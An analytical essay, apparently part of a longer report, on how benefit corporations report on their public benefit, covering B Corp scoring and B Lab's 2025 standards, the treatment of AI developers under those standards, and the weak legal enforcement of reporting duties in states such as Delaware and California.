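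Companies also seldom explain why they report on some subjects and not others. Larger companies often explain this with a materiality analysis, in which they work out which issues matter most, usually by asking the people affected. Goodpoint found that 32 percent of reports included one. Italian law doesn't require a materiality analysis, but without one a reader can't tell whether a company left out a subject because it was unimportant or because the results were embarrassing.

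### Activities reported in place of effects

A complete report can still leave a reader unsure whether the company did any good, because companies often report activities, such as money given or hours volunteered, rather than their effects. An effect is a change in people's lives or in the environment that would not have happened without the company.

ArtLifting, a Boston PBC that helps homeless people sell their artwork, shows the difference. According to Horton, it worked with 48 artists in 2013 and 120 in 2017, and five of the original 48 were no longer homeless. The number of artists measures activity, while the number who found homes comes much closer to measuring an effect. But some of those five might have found homes anyway, and estimating how many would require comparing the artists with similar people ArtLifting didn't help.

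Few companies go that far. Goodpoint's 9 percent is about 11 of 120 companies. *Organizations with Impact* found that, with rare exceptions, companies treated impact as their ability to achieve their own goals, as in the earlier example of the PBC that counted water filters.

Activity figures can fail to show even how much a company did. Horton quotes Murray's criticism of King Arthur Flour's 2013 report, which Murray considered one of the most professional he had seen. The company reported giving $100,000 in "dollars, goods, and time", but a reader could not tell how it had valued the goods and time, who received them, or how large the gift was for a company of its size. It also reported setting up a recycling system but did not state how much it recycled.

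Researchers' scoring can also favor activities over outcomes. Under the weights that Riso and colleagues used, a sentence reporting a gift of €5,000 gets three points, while one reporting that forty people found housing gets two. These weights are reasonable for measuring how precise a sentence is, but a company could raise its score by listing more donations without learning anything more about what they achieved.

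Not every small company can reasonably be expected to measure its effects properly. A bakery, for example, can't run a trial with a comparison group. Sometimes an activity figure is enough because other people have already established the effect, so a company that supplies a proven medicine can reasonably report the number of doses. Reporting activity instead of effects is most of a problem where the link between the activity and the benefit is uncertain, as with training, awareness campaigns and most community programs.

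### Two listed food companies

Vita Coco (coconut water) and Vital Farms (eggs) are both listed PBCs in the food business and certified B Corps, so their reports should be easier to compare than most.

| | Vita Coco | Vital Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Products that are "better for consumers and better for the world" | "To improve the lives of people, animals and the planet through food" |
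| Who chooses the goals | The company, under its own three-part strategy | The company, whose internal impact team also measures progress |
| Examples of figures | More than $439,800 of in-kind donations and 506,900 people reached through programs (2025 report) | B Corp score of 98.6, including 32.7 for environment and 25.1 for workers (March 2025) |
| Measure that a reader can follow over time | Seedlings distributed, with a goal of 10 million by 2030 | B Corp score, which B Lab reassesses every three years |
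| Outside check | B Corp certification, since 2021 | B Corp certification, since 2015 |

Vita Coco's figures in the table all measure activity. A reader could compare the value of its donations with another company's if both valued their goods in the same way. The number of people reached is less useful, because each company decides what counts as reaching someone. Giving someone a free drink and teaching someone for a year could each count as one person reached. Whether the seedlings raise farmers' incomes depends on how many survive and how much they yield.

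Vital Farms (2026) says its egg-packing plant in Missouri has natural lighting and ergonomic features that support its workers. This describes the building, but to tell whether the design helps workers, a reader would need injury rates or staff turnover from before and after the features were added, or from a similar plant without them. Injury rates would also be among the easier figures to compare with another food company's.

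The B Corp score is the only measure that both companies are certain to share, and even it is an imperfect comparison because B Lab adjusts its questions to a company's size, industry and market. The score also fits Vital Farms' stated purpose poorly, because none of its five parts (community, workers, environment, governance and customers) is specifically about animals, one of the three things the company says it exists to help. Some of the underlying questions may deal with animal welfare, but a reader can't work out the answers from the total.

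Vita Coco's *2025 Impact Report* discloses a piece of bad news in a footnote: the company stopped producing Ever & Ever, its sustainably packaged water, in 2024, and the remaining stock "did not meaningfully contribute to our business". The footnote's explanation is about sales, though a company with environmental aims might have discussed the end of such a product as a setback and explained what went wrong.

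### Whether a company's own measures allow comparison over time

Different missions need different evidence, as supporters of Delaware's flexibility argue. A count of coconut seedlings is useful for Vita Coco but not for Vital Farms, which needs evidence about hens.

But this argument applies only to comparisons between companies. A single company's figures should still be comparable from year to year, because a measure chosen to suit its mission should still suit that mission a year later, unless the mission or the business has changed.

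Vita Coco's seedling count does fairly well on this test. When it announced its 2024 report, Vita Coco (2025) said it had helped distribute more than 1 million seedlings to date and repeated its goal of 10 million by 2030. To reach that goal, it would have to distribute an average of about 1.5 million a year for the next six years, which is more each year than in the program's whole history. Quiver Quantitative, a market-data website, puts the total at 1.15 million and lists the distance from the goal as a potential negative. Outsiders can work out how far the company is from its goal because it chose a clear unit and a date, and kept to them.

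One weakness of the count is that a running total can only rise. If the company distributed 500,000 seedlings one year and 50,000 the next, the total would still reach a new high. Reporting each year's number next to the total would fix this with almost no extra work.

The choice of measure can determine a report's conclusion in advance, as an example from Horton shows. A critic had accused Patagonia of hypocrisy for urging customers to buy less while recording $500 million in sales. Horton replied with a hypothetical case in which Patagonia goes from 10,000 customers buying ten garments each to 20,000 buying seven each. Total purchases rise from 100,000 garments to 140,000, but purchases per customer fall by 30 percent, and Horton suggests that publishing the per-customer figure would help to answer the critics.

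In that example, though, Patagonia's total sales rise from 100,000 garments to 140,000. The environment may well benefit if, as Horton assumes, the new customers would otherwise have bought less durable clothes from competitors, but not if they would have bought nothing. The figure per customer is the same in both cases, so Patagonia could publish it every year without showing whether the campaign worked. *Organizations with Impact* warns of this problem, noting that indicators can be "self-referential" if the company has not first worked out which issues matter.

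Nobody seems to have measured how often benefit corporations change or drop the metrics they report. Riso and colleagues coded one report per company, and *Organizations with Impact* mixed reports from different years and did not compare performance. Neither study could have detected that a company reported its water use one year and left it out the next. To find such cases, a researcher would need to compare several years of reports from the same companies.

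Italy's rule on future goals partly solves this problem, because readers can check each year's goals against the next year's report. This works only if the goals are specific. A company can't fail to keep a promise to "support local communities", so readers can't use that promise to judge its progress.

### Horton's proposal for a federal form

Horton wanted to replace self-chosen measures with common ones. He reviewed reports from twenty benefit corporations and found that no two were alike in what they measured or how. Patagonia, for example, gave its B Lab score of 152, while Seventh Generation, which makes cleaning products, reported that its greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by 32 percent since 2012. Both present themselves as environmentally responsible, but readers could not tell from these figures which was doing more good.

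Horton proposed in 2019 that Congress require every benefit corporation to file a yearly form, the BC-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees disclosure by listed companies. This requirement would replace the states' reporting rules, and the forms would appear on a public website. Each form would have one part for financial statements and executives' pay and another for social disclosures. Small companies would also have to file, though perhaps a shorter form or only every second year.

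Horton would leave the SEC to draw up the list of social disclosures with help from a body such as B Lab or the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board. He suggested that the questions could vary by industry. A clothing company, for example, might state what share of its products contained petroleum-based textiles, how much water it used in dyeing, and what its workers earned in each country.

One objection is that the SEC has more important work. Horton answers that the states have managed benefit reporting badly, much as they managed financial disclosure before Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Congress acted after a stock market crash that had ruined investors across the country, whereas many benefit corporations are small firms with few owners. The SEC, which supervises the largest companies in America, would also be collecting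 forms from these small firms.

Another objection is that existing securities law already covers the subject. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board argues that listed companies must disclose social and environmental matters likely to affect their revenue, such as a drinks company's access to clean water. Horton replies that the SEC has not read its rules that way. In 1975 it declined to require social disclosure, partly because few investors seemed interested. The number of socially responsible mutual funds has since grown, from 144 in 1997 to 1,002 in a 2016 count. But even if the SEC changed its position, only listed companies would be affected. Horton could name only one listed benefit corporation when he wrote, the education company Laureate. Vital Farms and Vita Coco have joined it since, but most benefit corporations remain private.

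A federal form with a balance sheet would be a new expense for a small company that now writes two pages or nothing. Horton argues that the form would cost companies about the same as the state rules or less, since they already pay to prepare benefit reports. This is hard to accept because most of them publish no report, and because his estimate of current costs includes B Lab's fees for voluntary certification, which ran from $500 to $50,000 at the time.

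The hardest objection, raised by some scholars, is that social impact is extremely difficult or even impossible to measure. Horton points out that financial accounting was also immature in 1933, and that the SEC did not incorporate generally accepted accounting principles into its requirements until 1938. He would begin with things that are easy to count, such as emissions, training hours, injuries and the pay of women relative to men, and add harder ones later.

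Accountants, however, had a common unit in money. They could disagree about how to value a factory and still express the answer in dollars. There is no such unit for adding up benefits to homeless artists, hens and coconut farmers. Two other scholars whom Horton quotes, Ronnie Cohen and Gabriele Lingenfelter, suggest ratios that any company could report, such as the share of expenses spent on its benefit and the share of stakeholders who receive it. These ratios could be compared across missions, but they measure effort and reach, not whether the benefit worked, so a company that spent heavily on a useless program would look good.

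A federal form with Horton's industry questions would help most with the resource use and harms that companies in the same industry share, and least with the particular benefit each was set up to provide. Two clothing companies can both report the water they use in dyeing, and a reader can compare the two by dividing by the number of garments. But it is difficult to think of an equivalent list for ArtLifting, which has few direct competitors and a purpose of its own.

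## B Corp scores as a third-party standard

Benefit corporations have no common form like the one Horton proposed, but many have used B Lab's free questionnaire. Until recently it produced a single score, which B Lab checked only if the company applied for B Corp certification. A passing score could hide a very poor result in one area. In 2025 B Lab published new standards that replace the score with minimum requirements, but few companies had certified under them by September 2026.

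### How a company earned its score

The questionnaire is called the B Impact Assessment. A company answered questions that varied with its size and sector, and its answers earned points in five areas: governance, workers, community, environment and customers. It needed 80 points to qualify for certification. According to the law firm Linklaters, 200 points were available in total and no area had a minimum score.

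A single answer could add very little to a company's score. In B Lab's review of the assessment of Les Prés Rient Bio, a subsidiary of the food group Danone, a question about the company's written mission statement was worth up to 0.33 points, and the company earned 0.17.

Companies could earn further points for an "impact business model", B Lab's term for a business designed to benefit a particular group, such as by hiring people who struggle to find work. B Lab's *Overview of Changes in Version 6 of the BIA* (2018) announced that the next version, due in January 2019, would remove a cap of 90 on these points. The cap was above the pass mark, so even before the change a company could pass without doing well in anything else.

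The same document acknowledges a weakness in the previous version, which asked whether a company measured its social and environmental performance but not whether it measured what mattered most. The answers to the revised question range from tracking measures chosen "based on company mission or executive decision" to measuring outcomes over time. This is an improvement, but all of these answers describe how a company measures its performance, not what it found.

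Once a company submitted an assessment with at least 80 points, a B Lab analyst reviewed its answers and supporting documents. B Lab tells applicants that scores very commonly drop by at least 5 to 10 points during this review. Many questions give credit only for activities that the company has written into a policy or can support with figures it has already compiled. B Lab suggests that companies with 80 to 85 points work on improvements while they wait, in case their scores fall below 80. Certified companies had to repeat the process every three years, according to the trade publication Just Food.

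Another law firm, A&L Goodbody, describes certification under this system as "contingent on self-reporting". This is partly fair, because B Lab's analysts checked the answers, but largely against documents the company had supplied.

### Using the questionnaire without the review

A benefit corporation could fill in the questionnaire, print the result in its benefit report and have no further contact with B Lab. This satisfied state laws that require a third-party standard. Beyond the free assessment, certification required a review with supporting documents, a disclosure questionnaire, background checks and changes to the company's governing documents, according to Boise State University's *Certified B Corporation FAQ*.

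The same number can therefore mean different things. Suppose two companies each give themselves 84 points. One applies for certification, loses 7 points in the review and fails with 77. The other prints 84 in its benefit report, where it looks like a pass. Nobody has asked the second company for evidence, so its score could well be the less accurate of the two.

It is hard to know how inflated unreviewed scores are. B Lab's figure of 5 to 10 points describes companies that had reached 80 and applied. Those companies needed to reach a threshold, so they had a reason to interpret doubtful questions generously. A company that only wants a number for its report has no threshold to reach, but it also doesn't expect anyone to check its answers.

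### What adding up points hides

Three invented companies show how the total works.

| Area | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Workers | 5 | 17 | 16 |
| Community | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| Environment | 45 | 16 | 16 |
| Customers | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 82 | 82 | 79 |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Companies A and B have the same total score, although A has less than a third of B's points for workers. Company C fails certification, even though it scores higher than A in every area except the environment. A can therefore display the B Corp logo and C can't, although C would be the better choice for someone looking for a decent employer.

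The total can also rise while part of a company's performance gets worse. If Company A lost 3 of its 5 points for workers and gained 4 for the environment, its score would rise to 83. A benefit report that gave only the total would show a small improvement but not the decline for workers.

Real companies could also lose many points in one area and still reach 80. Vital Farms scored 98.6 in March 2025, including 25.1 points for workers. It could have lost 18.6 of those, nearly three quarters, and still reached 80. Nothing suggests that Vital Farms treats its workers badly, and readers can check its score for workers because it publishes the score for each area.

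Adding up points assumes that a benefit to one group can make up for neglecting another. That may be reasonable for an investor who wants a rough overall ranking, but it is less reasonable in a benefit report, because the people who benefit are not the people who are neglected. For example, putting solar panels on a warehouse roof does not make an unsafe job in the warehouse any safer.

Most harms didn't affect a company's total score. Companies earned points for good practices, while B Lab reviewed harmful industries and practices separately. According to B Lab's *Risk Standards and Controversial Issues*, this review used the disclosure questionnaire, background checks and a public complaints process, and companies in some industries had to meet additional minimum standards. A company that sought certification could fail at this stage despite a high score. A company that used its score only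 for its benefit report faced no such review, so the score could be accurate and still omit the company's most serious harm.

### Whether certification changes what companies do

Certified companies are better than average by B Lab's criteria. Fortune (2020) gave the median score of ordinary businesses as 50.9, about 29 points below the pass mark of 80. But this gap would exist even if certification had no effect, because B Lab turns away companies that score below the pass mark. Measuring the effect of certification would require knowing how the same companies would have behaved without it.

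The limited evidence from benefit reports is mixed on whether certification changes how companies behave. The pattern the Wilburns found among the best reports suggests that certification partly selects companies that were already doing well. Cianos's interviews suggest that it does change behavior, but people who have worked hard for a certificate have some motive to believe it made a difference.

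Comparing a company's scores from one certification to the next would give only limited evidence of whether its impact had improved. B Lab's website gave each company an "improvement report", which listed the questions where it could still earn points and how difficult those points were to get. A company could raise its score by raising wages, but it could also do so by writing down a policy it already followed or by changing its governing documents, neither of which would increase workers' pay.

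The questions have also changed. B Lab says it has updated its standards six times in more than 18 years, so a company's scores from 2012 and 2022 may not measure the same things. The average score across all B Corps can also change because new companies have joined. *New chapter for B Corp* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that the number of B Corps in the United Kingdom grew from 62 to more than 3,000 in just over a decade.

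Comparing companies that scored just above 80 with those just below may not separate effect from selection, because the two groups may differ in other ways. B Lab encouraged companies near the line to keep improving until they passed, so those that stayed below may have been poorer or less determined, and either difference could explain why they later behaved worse.

Studies of growth have a similar problem. A company that is already expanding can more easily pay the fees and spare the staff time for certification, so faster growth among B Corps would not show that certification helped them. A more convincing study would compare each company's growth before and after it certified with growth over the same years at similar companies that certified later.

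### Havas, Nespresso and Dr. Bronner's

The best-known disputes over B Corp certification have not been about companies with low scores. In July 2024, four agencies in the advertising group Havas (Havas London, Havas Lemz, Havas New York and Havas Immerse) lost their certification because of the group's work for the oil company Shell. DeSmog's *Havas Agencies Lose B Corp Status Over Work For Shell* (2024) reports that none of the four worked directly with Shell. B Lab UK decided that the group's choices still counted because Havas used a common brand across its agencies. It found that Havas had breached the Declaration of Interdependence, a statement of values that every B Corp signs.

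According to City AM's *Havas London stripped of B Corp status after Shell investigation*, B Lab first offered to suspend the certificates while Havas took corrective steps, and revoked them after Havas refused to take those steps. B Lab also declared the rest of the group ineligible.

B Lab could publicly take away a label that the agencies had used to attract clients and staff, but it could not fine Havas or make it drop Shell. Havas apparently preferred losing the label to doing what B Lab asked. Losing certification also doesn't change a company's legal form, so a benefit corporation that lost it would still have to give its shareholders a benefit report. A company that used only the free questionnaire would have no certification for B Lab to withdraw.

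Another dispute concerned large multinationals. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that some in the B Corp community criticized the certification of Nespresso, the coffee company owned by Nestlé. It noted that the World Health Organization had for decades criticized Nestlé's marketing of breast milk substitutes as harmful and deceptive. Nestlé's head of public affairs, Rob Cameron, answered that Nespresso continued to improve its operations, for instance through regenerative agriculture and simpler recycling, and that the company recognized that people disagreed about which businesses should be certified.

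The soap company Dr. Bronner's went further and dropped its certification. It had been a B Corp since 2015 and, according to ASI's *Dr. Bronner's Drops B Corp Certification, Sparking Debate* (2025), said its score of 206.7 was the highest of any company. That exceeds the 200 points usually given as the total, perhaps because B Lab had removed the cap on business-model points. Dr. Bronner's said that the certification's integrity had "become compromised" and that staying would contradict its mission. It pointed to the certification of Unilever Australia and Nespresso in 2022 and Nestlé Health Sciences in 2023, and accused B Lab of failing to ensure that companies wouldn't use the certificate to mislead consumers.

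B Lab responds to such critics that improving large companies matters because they have large effects. It says that it did not design its new standards to accommodate multinationals, and that bigger companies have to answer more and harder questions. In FoodPrint's *Dr. Bronner’s dumped its B Corp certification. Was it the right move?*, a B Lab spokesperson said the organization had been working with its community to strengthen the standards and would publish new ones in early 2025.

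B Lab has a reasonable case for admitting large companies, but the score was a poor way to do it. A customer who sees the same logo on Nespresso's coffee and Dr. Bronner's soap can't tell that the soap company scored more than twice the points needed to pass. Dr. Bronner's departure also makes a missing logo harder to interpret. Within about a year of each other, Havas's agencies lost their certification because B Lab thought they had fallen short of its values, and Dr. Bronner's gave up its own because it thought B Lab had fallen short of those values.

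### Minimum requirements in place of a score

B Lab published its new standards on April 8, 2025. It had announced the review in December 2020, more than a year before Nespresso's certification, so critics of multinationals can't have started the process, though they may have influenced the result. *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification* (Pioneers Post, 2025) reports that B Lab received more than 26,000 pieces of feedback from 67 countries and held 70 focus groups. European Union rules on environmental marketing, which require companies to have sustainability claims verified, also pushed B Lab toward change.

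A company must now meet requirements in each of seven topics. B Lab lists these as governance, climate change, other environmental effects, human rights, workers' pay and conditions ("fair work"), diversity and inclusion, and dealings with governments and participation in wider efforts at change. The requirements depend on the company's size and sector. For instance, a large company needs climate targets that an outside body has validated, while a smaller one needs only a plan.

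| | Points system | Standards published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A score, with 80 needed to pass | Pass or fail, with no score |
| A weak area | Points from other areas can make up for it | The company must still meet that topic's requirements |
| Who checks | B Lab's analysts | Outside auditors |
| Cycle | Three years | Five years, with requirements due at the start, in year three and in year five |
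| Improvement | Expected | Required |
| Business designed around a particular benefit | Extra points | Not yet recognized |

Company A from the earlier example would now fail if its treatment of workers fell short of the fair work requirements, however good its environmental record. This fixes the most obvious fault of the old total. Using outside auditors is also an improvement in principle, since B Lab no longer judges the companies that pay to use its label. B Lab's *Who is eligible to be a B Corp?* says that auditors assess every applicant, keep assessing companies through the five-year cycle and review how they correct any failures.

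Dr. Bronner’s (2025) called the new standards a great improvement but not enough to prevent greenwashing, and did not change its decision to leave.

The change also has drawbacks for benefit reports. A company that barely meets the requirements gets the same result as one that far exceeds them. B Lab considered an "exceeds" category for strong performers but dropped it, saying that meeting the requirements is enough to show impact and that it wants companies to focus on collective progress. Readers will also lose a figure they could follow over time. Vital Farms will not get a new score when it recertifies, so it will lose the only measure it shared with Vita Coco.

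A benefit corporation often exists to provide one particular benefit, and the old assessment gave some credit for that through impact business models. B Lab also left these out of the new standards, citing EU rules and a lack of time and resources, and says it is redesigning them. Until it does, a company that exists to house homeless people can pass by meeting the general requirements, and readers can't tell from its certificate whether it houses anyone.

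### The change in late 2026

The switch to B Lab's new standards has been slow. BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026) reported the first nine certifications on June 16, more than a year after the standards were published. By early September, Sillitoe counted 20 companies in the first British group, including the fashion brand Mulberry and the food company Huel. That was less than 1 percent of the country's B Corps, and nearly all of the others had qualified under the older points system.

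All new applications and renewals now use the new standards, according to B Lab UK's *The new B Lab Standards (V2)*. B Lab expected companies that market to consumers in the European Union to submit their evidence for audit by July 15, 2026, and asked those that missed the date to sign an amendment to their B Corp agreement. From September 27, when the EU rules took effect, a company that had neither recertified nor signed would lose the right to call itself a B Corp. For a few years, companies certified under the old and new standards will use the same logo, although the two tests are very different.

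### What the standards ask about AI

Under B Lab's new standards, all but the smallest companies must answer 14 yes-or-no questions about risky practices, set out in *Foundation Requirements*. One is whether the company distributed "a digital product that uses artificial intelligence" in the past fiscal year. A firm that sells a recipe app with an AI feature and a developer of the world's most capable models would both answer yes.

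None of the 14 questions asks how much harm a product could do or how likely that harm is. Several ask whether a product, such as hazardous chemicals, brings in at least 10 percent of revenue, which measures how much the company depends on it. Another asks whether the company has had a fatality or a safety penalty in the past three years, and a company whose product could cause a disaster but has not yet done so can truthfully answer no.

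Answering yes doesn't disqualify a company. B Lab's *Managing negative impact through the Foundation Requirement* explains that it can trigger additional requirements for identifying and reducing harm, which depend on the company's size and sector. It may add nothing for the largest companies, because these requirements already apply to them. In B Lab's example, a very large seller of hazardous chemicals has no new requirements to meet but must consider the chemicals in the environmental assessment it already has to do.

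B Lab has also done little to check these answers. It said in its *August 2025 FAQs* (2025) that it would publish them without verifying them, and would investigate if someone complained that a company had misrepresented its risks. B Lab said the same in an early version of the guidance, *Managing Negative Impacts Through Foundation Requirement*. The June 2026 version drops that passage but does not say that anyone now verifies the answers. It also tells companies that they need not submit answers yet, because B Lab is still building the questions into its online platform. B Lab lists no change to the questions themselves in its February 2026 update.

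The human rights requirements come closer to covering catastrophic risk. B Lab's *Impact Topic Summary for Human Rights* requires large companies to identify their most important human rights issues at the start and publish them by year three. By then they must also be working to prevent and reduce "actual and potential" harms, and the very largest must complete a full human rights impact assessment by year five. An AI developer could reasonably include helping someone build a biological weapon among its issues, on the grounds that this would violate a great many people's human rights. But the company chooses which issues to list, and the summary does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities or any level of risk at which a company should hold back a product. Year five is also very late for a company that releases several models a year.

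Another requirement, aimed mainly at the largest companies, could cover catastrophic risk more directly. B Lab's *Foundation Requirements and Scoping* requires companies to look for important topics that the standards don't address, set targets for them and report progress every year. A developer that took this seriously could set targets for its safety testing, and would then have to report on them. It would still choose the targets itself, which is roughly what Delaware law already requires of a public benefit corporation's board.

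A frontier AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI would have to apply and pass an audit to become a B Corp, whatever its legal form. AI is not on B Lab's list of ineligible industries, which covers fossil fuels, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco and weapons. A developer with military customers would need to read the weapons rule closely, since B Lab rewrote its eligibility criteria in February 2026. Certification would be decent evidence about a developer's wages, emissions and governance, but weak evidence about whether its models are safe. A company can meet the published human rights requirements and answer all 14 risk questions honestly without testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

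## Who enforces reporting duties, and how often

Hardly anyone enforces the duty to produce a benefit report. In most states, only company insiders, mainly shareholders and directors, can sue over the report. They can seldom win damages, and there is no known case in which they tried. Minnesota is the main exception, because officials there revoke the benefit corporation status of companies that don't file. A company faces a bigger legal risk if it makes false statements to the public, as California accused OpenAI of doing in a suit filed in November 2026. But the laws behind that suit apply to businesses of every legal form.

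### Who can sue

The usual remedy is the benefit enforcement proceeding, a lawsuit over a company's failure to pursue its public benefit or meet its other duties under the benefit corporation statute. Under B Lab's model statute, this proceeding is the only way to sue over these failures, so anyone who isn't allowed to start one can't sue over them.

*Section 14623* of the California Corporations Code has a fairly typical list of who may start a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company can bring the case itself. A shareholder, a director, anyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company's parent, or anyone named in the company's articles or bylaws can bring it on the company's behalf. California sets no minimum holding for shareholders, but the model legislation and some states require at least 2 percent of the shares, as Murray notes.

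Customers and the public can't sue to enforce the reporting duty, even where the law says the report is for them. If a company has no website and ignores a customer's request for its report, the customer can't take the company to court over it.

A company could change this by using its articles to give outsiders the right to sue. A clothing company might name a garment workers' union, for example, and a food company might name an animal welfare charity. But this is voluntary, and the companies that most need watching are presumably the least likely to do it.

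States also differ in what a proceeding can be about. The Model covers the violation of any "obligation, duty, or standard of conduct" in the statute, which plainly includes the duty to report. The Vermont Statutes' *Right of action* section and New Jersey's law, as reproduced by FindLaw, refer instead to the duties of directors and officers and to the company's benefit purposes. If the duty to report falls on the company, as it does under the Model, a company in either state could argue that nobody can use the proceeding to demand a missing report. But the ban on other kinds of lawsuit has the same scope, so a shareholder could reply that an ordinary suit must then be possible.

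### Delaware's 2 percent rule

Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits who can sue over the directors' balancing duty, though Delaware does not call such a suit a benefit enforcement proceeding. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

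This rule has become stricter. The earlier version, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A stockholder with a small holding might have tried to avoid the threshold by suing in their own name. The current text also covers individual suits and "any other type of action".

The difficulty of meeting the threshold depends on the company's size and whether it is listed. In a startup worth $20 million, 2 percent is $400,000, and many early investors will own that much. In a private company worth $900 billion, about half the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, it is $18 billion. If that company listed its shares, a stockholder with $2 million of stock could sue, which is 9,000 times less. The rule therefore gives very large private PBCs the most protection from lawsuits.

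Section 367 does not mention the statement that a PBC must send its stockholders, so on a plain reading, a stockholder with a single share could ask a court to order the company to send an overdue statement. But the subchapter contains no penalty for failing to send it.

| | California benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over the benefit | The company, any shareholder or director, owners of 5 percent of the parent, and anyone named in the articles or bylaws | Stockholders with 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million of shares if that is less and the company is listed |
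| Customers and the public | Only if the company names them | No |
| Money damages | None from the company for failing to create a benefit | Directors are largely protected |
| Plaintiff's costs | The court may award them if the company had no justification | No special rule |

### What a court can order

Most statutes rule out money damages, the remedy that usually makes a lawsuit worth bringing. Under the Model, a benefit corporation is not liable for damages for failing to pursue or create a public benefit, and Murray points out that its directors and officers aren't either. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* section also excludes damages.

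There are decent reasons for this. When a shareholder sues on a company's behalf, any money recovered belongs to the company, so a company that owed damages would be paying itself. Damages against directors would make more sense, but a judge would have to put a price on harms such as a company's failure to promote literacy. Directors who faced that risk might refuse to serve, or advise the company not to adopt the benefit corporation form.

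Delaware reaches a similar result less directly. Its general corporation law lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under Section 365, a director with no conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to balance the required interests, unless the charter provides otherwise. So if the charter has the usual protection, a director who neglects the public benefit will normally owe no damages.

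That leaves court orders, which work best when a report is missing, because a judge can order the company to write one. If a report is vague, the judge would have to decide how much detail is enough, and most statutes offer little guidance. If the report describes a program that did no good, ordering the company to rewrite it might not help anyone.

Even a shareholder with a strong case may not find it worth suing. Suppose someone owns 3 percent of a benefit corporation worth $5 million and wants its overdue report. The holding is worth $150,000, a lawsuit could easily use up much of that, and winning would produce a report that might be only three pages long. In California, the court can award the plaintiff's expenses if the company's failure was "without justification", but it doesn't have to. A shareholder with 3 percent can also probably get the same information by calling the chief executive.

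### States that penalize a missing report

A state agency can avoid these problems because it doesn't need to own shares or expect a profit from the case. According to Murray, a few states in 2015 had express penalties for failing to produce a report, but most did not and may have been relying on the enforcement proceeding.

Minnesota's revocation rule is the best documented of these penalties. The nine reinstatements on its 2023 list suggest that the state uses the rule and that some owners care enough about the status to recover it. In New Jersey, a company that keeps failing to deliver its report can also lose its status, but there seem to be no published figures on how often the state has applied this rule.

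Revocation works well on a company that values the label. A bakery that advertises itself as a benefit corporation has a reason to file on time, and filing is cheap. The penalty means much less to an owner who has forgotten about the status or regrets choosing it. It could even help a board that wants to abandon its public benefit. Under the Model, a company otherwise needs a two-thirds vote of its shareholders to give up the status, but the board could in principle stop filing and let the state revoke it.

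Revoking benefit corporation status would be an odd punishment for a company whose products could do great harm, because it would free the directors from the duty to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. A fine, or an order to publish the report, would not remove that duty.

### One decision and no known case about a report

Courts have said very little about benefit duties. A handful of web searches in late 2026 for lawsuits over these duties or over benefit reports turned up one written decision and no benefit enforcement proceedings. The searches did not cover court databases, so they could have missed cases, especially those that settled or were dismissed without a written opinion.

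*Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, says that the PBC statute had until then produced "almost no case law" on what directors owe stockholders when control of the company is sold. Delaware had passed the statute 13 years earlier.

Delaware's Court of Chancery issued the decision, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, on July 29, 2026. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the dispute. MPower Financing, a student loan company and a PBC, was running short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching its debt terms. Two of its lenders offered new financing that would raise their combined share of the company's common stock from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors hired advisers,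 looked for better terms elsewhere, and accepted the offer.

Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not done enough to get a good price. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 decision that requires directors of an ordinary Delaware company to seek the best price reasonably available when they sell control. The court held that this duty does not apply to PBC directors, who must also weigh other interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, called this a significant question that no court had decided before.

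The court then dismissed the case under the provision that protects informed and disinterested decisions. The plaintiffs had conceded the committee was independent. They objected only to how it tested the market for a better price, and did not claim that it had neglected students or anyone else. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claim again.

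The only decision found on PBC duties came in a suit by stockholders who wanted more money, and the company's status as a PBC helped the directors win. Nobody in the case was trying to enforce the public benefit. The court left open whether it might, in another case, ask if the directors' balancing was reasonable, which would be a harder test for a board to pass. Stockholders who own 2 percent of a PBC and believe it has abandoned its mission could still try to argue that the directors' balancing was unreasonable.

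Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest the law lists. This is sensible legal advice, and it may make some directors think harder. It also means the best evidence of how a board treated its public benefit will often be in minutes that outsiders can't read and that the company's lawyers helped prepare.

The lack of lawsuits over missing reports can't be due to compliance, because most of the companies that Murray and the Wilburns studied had not published a report. The weak rights described above explain it much better. We can infer almost nothing from the lack of lawsuits about how common misleading reports are, because outsiders and most shareholders usually have no way of noticing a false figure.

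### Whether investors will do it

The law leaves enforcement mostly to shareholders, so it depends largely on who they are. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The Future or Fancy*, studied every Delaware PBC they could identify that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. The 295 companies they found had raised more than $2.5 billion in total, an average of at least $8 million each. Much of the money came from ordinary, profit-seeking venture capital firms.

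Many such investors could easily meet the 2 percent threshold, but they have little reason to use it. A venture fund owes duties to its own investors, who expect a return. It might well sue over a bad sale, as MPower's stockholders did, but it is less likely to spend money forcing a company to pursue a benefit that goes to other people, unless neglecting that benefit also damages the business. Dorff and colleagues argue that PBC status is probably secondary when these firms decide whether to invest, and that the firms tolerate the wider purpose but want to be sure the company also has a profit motive.

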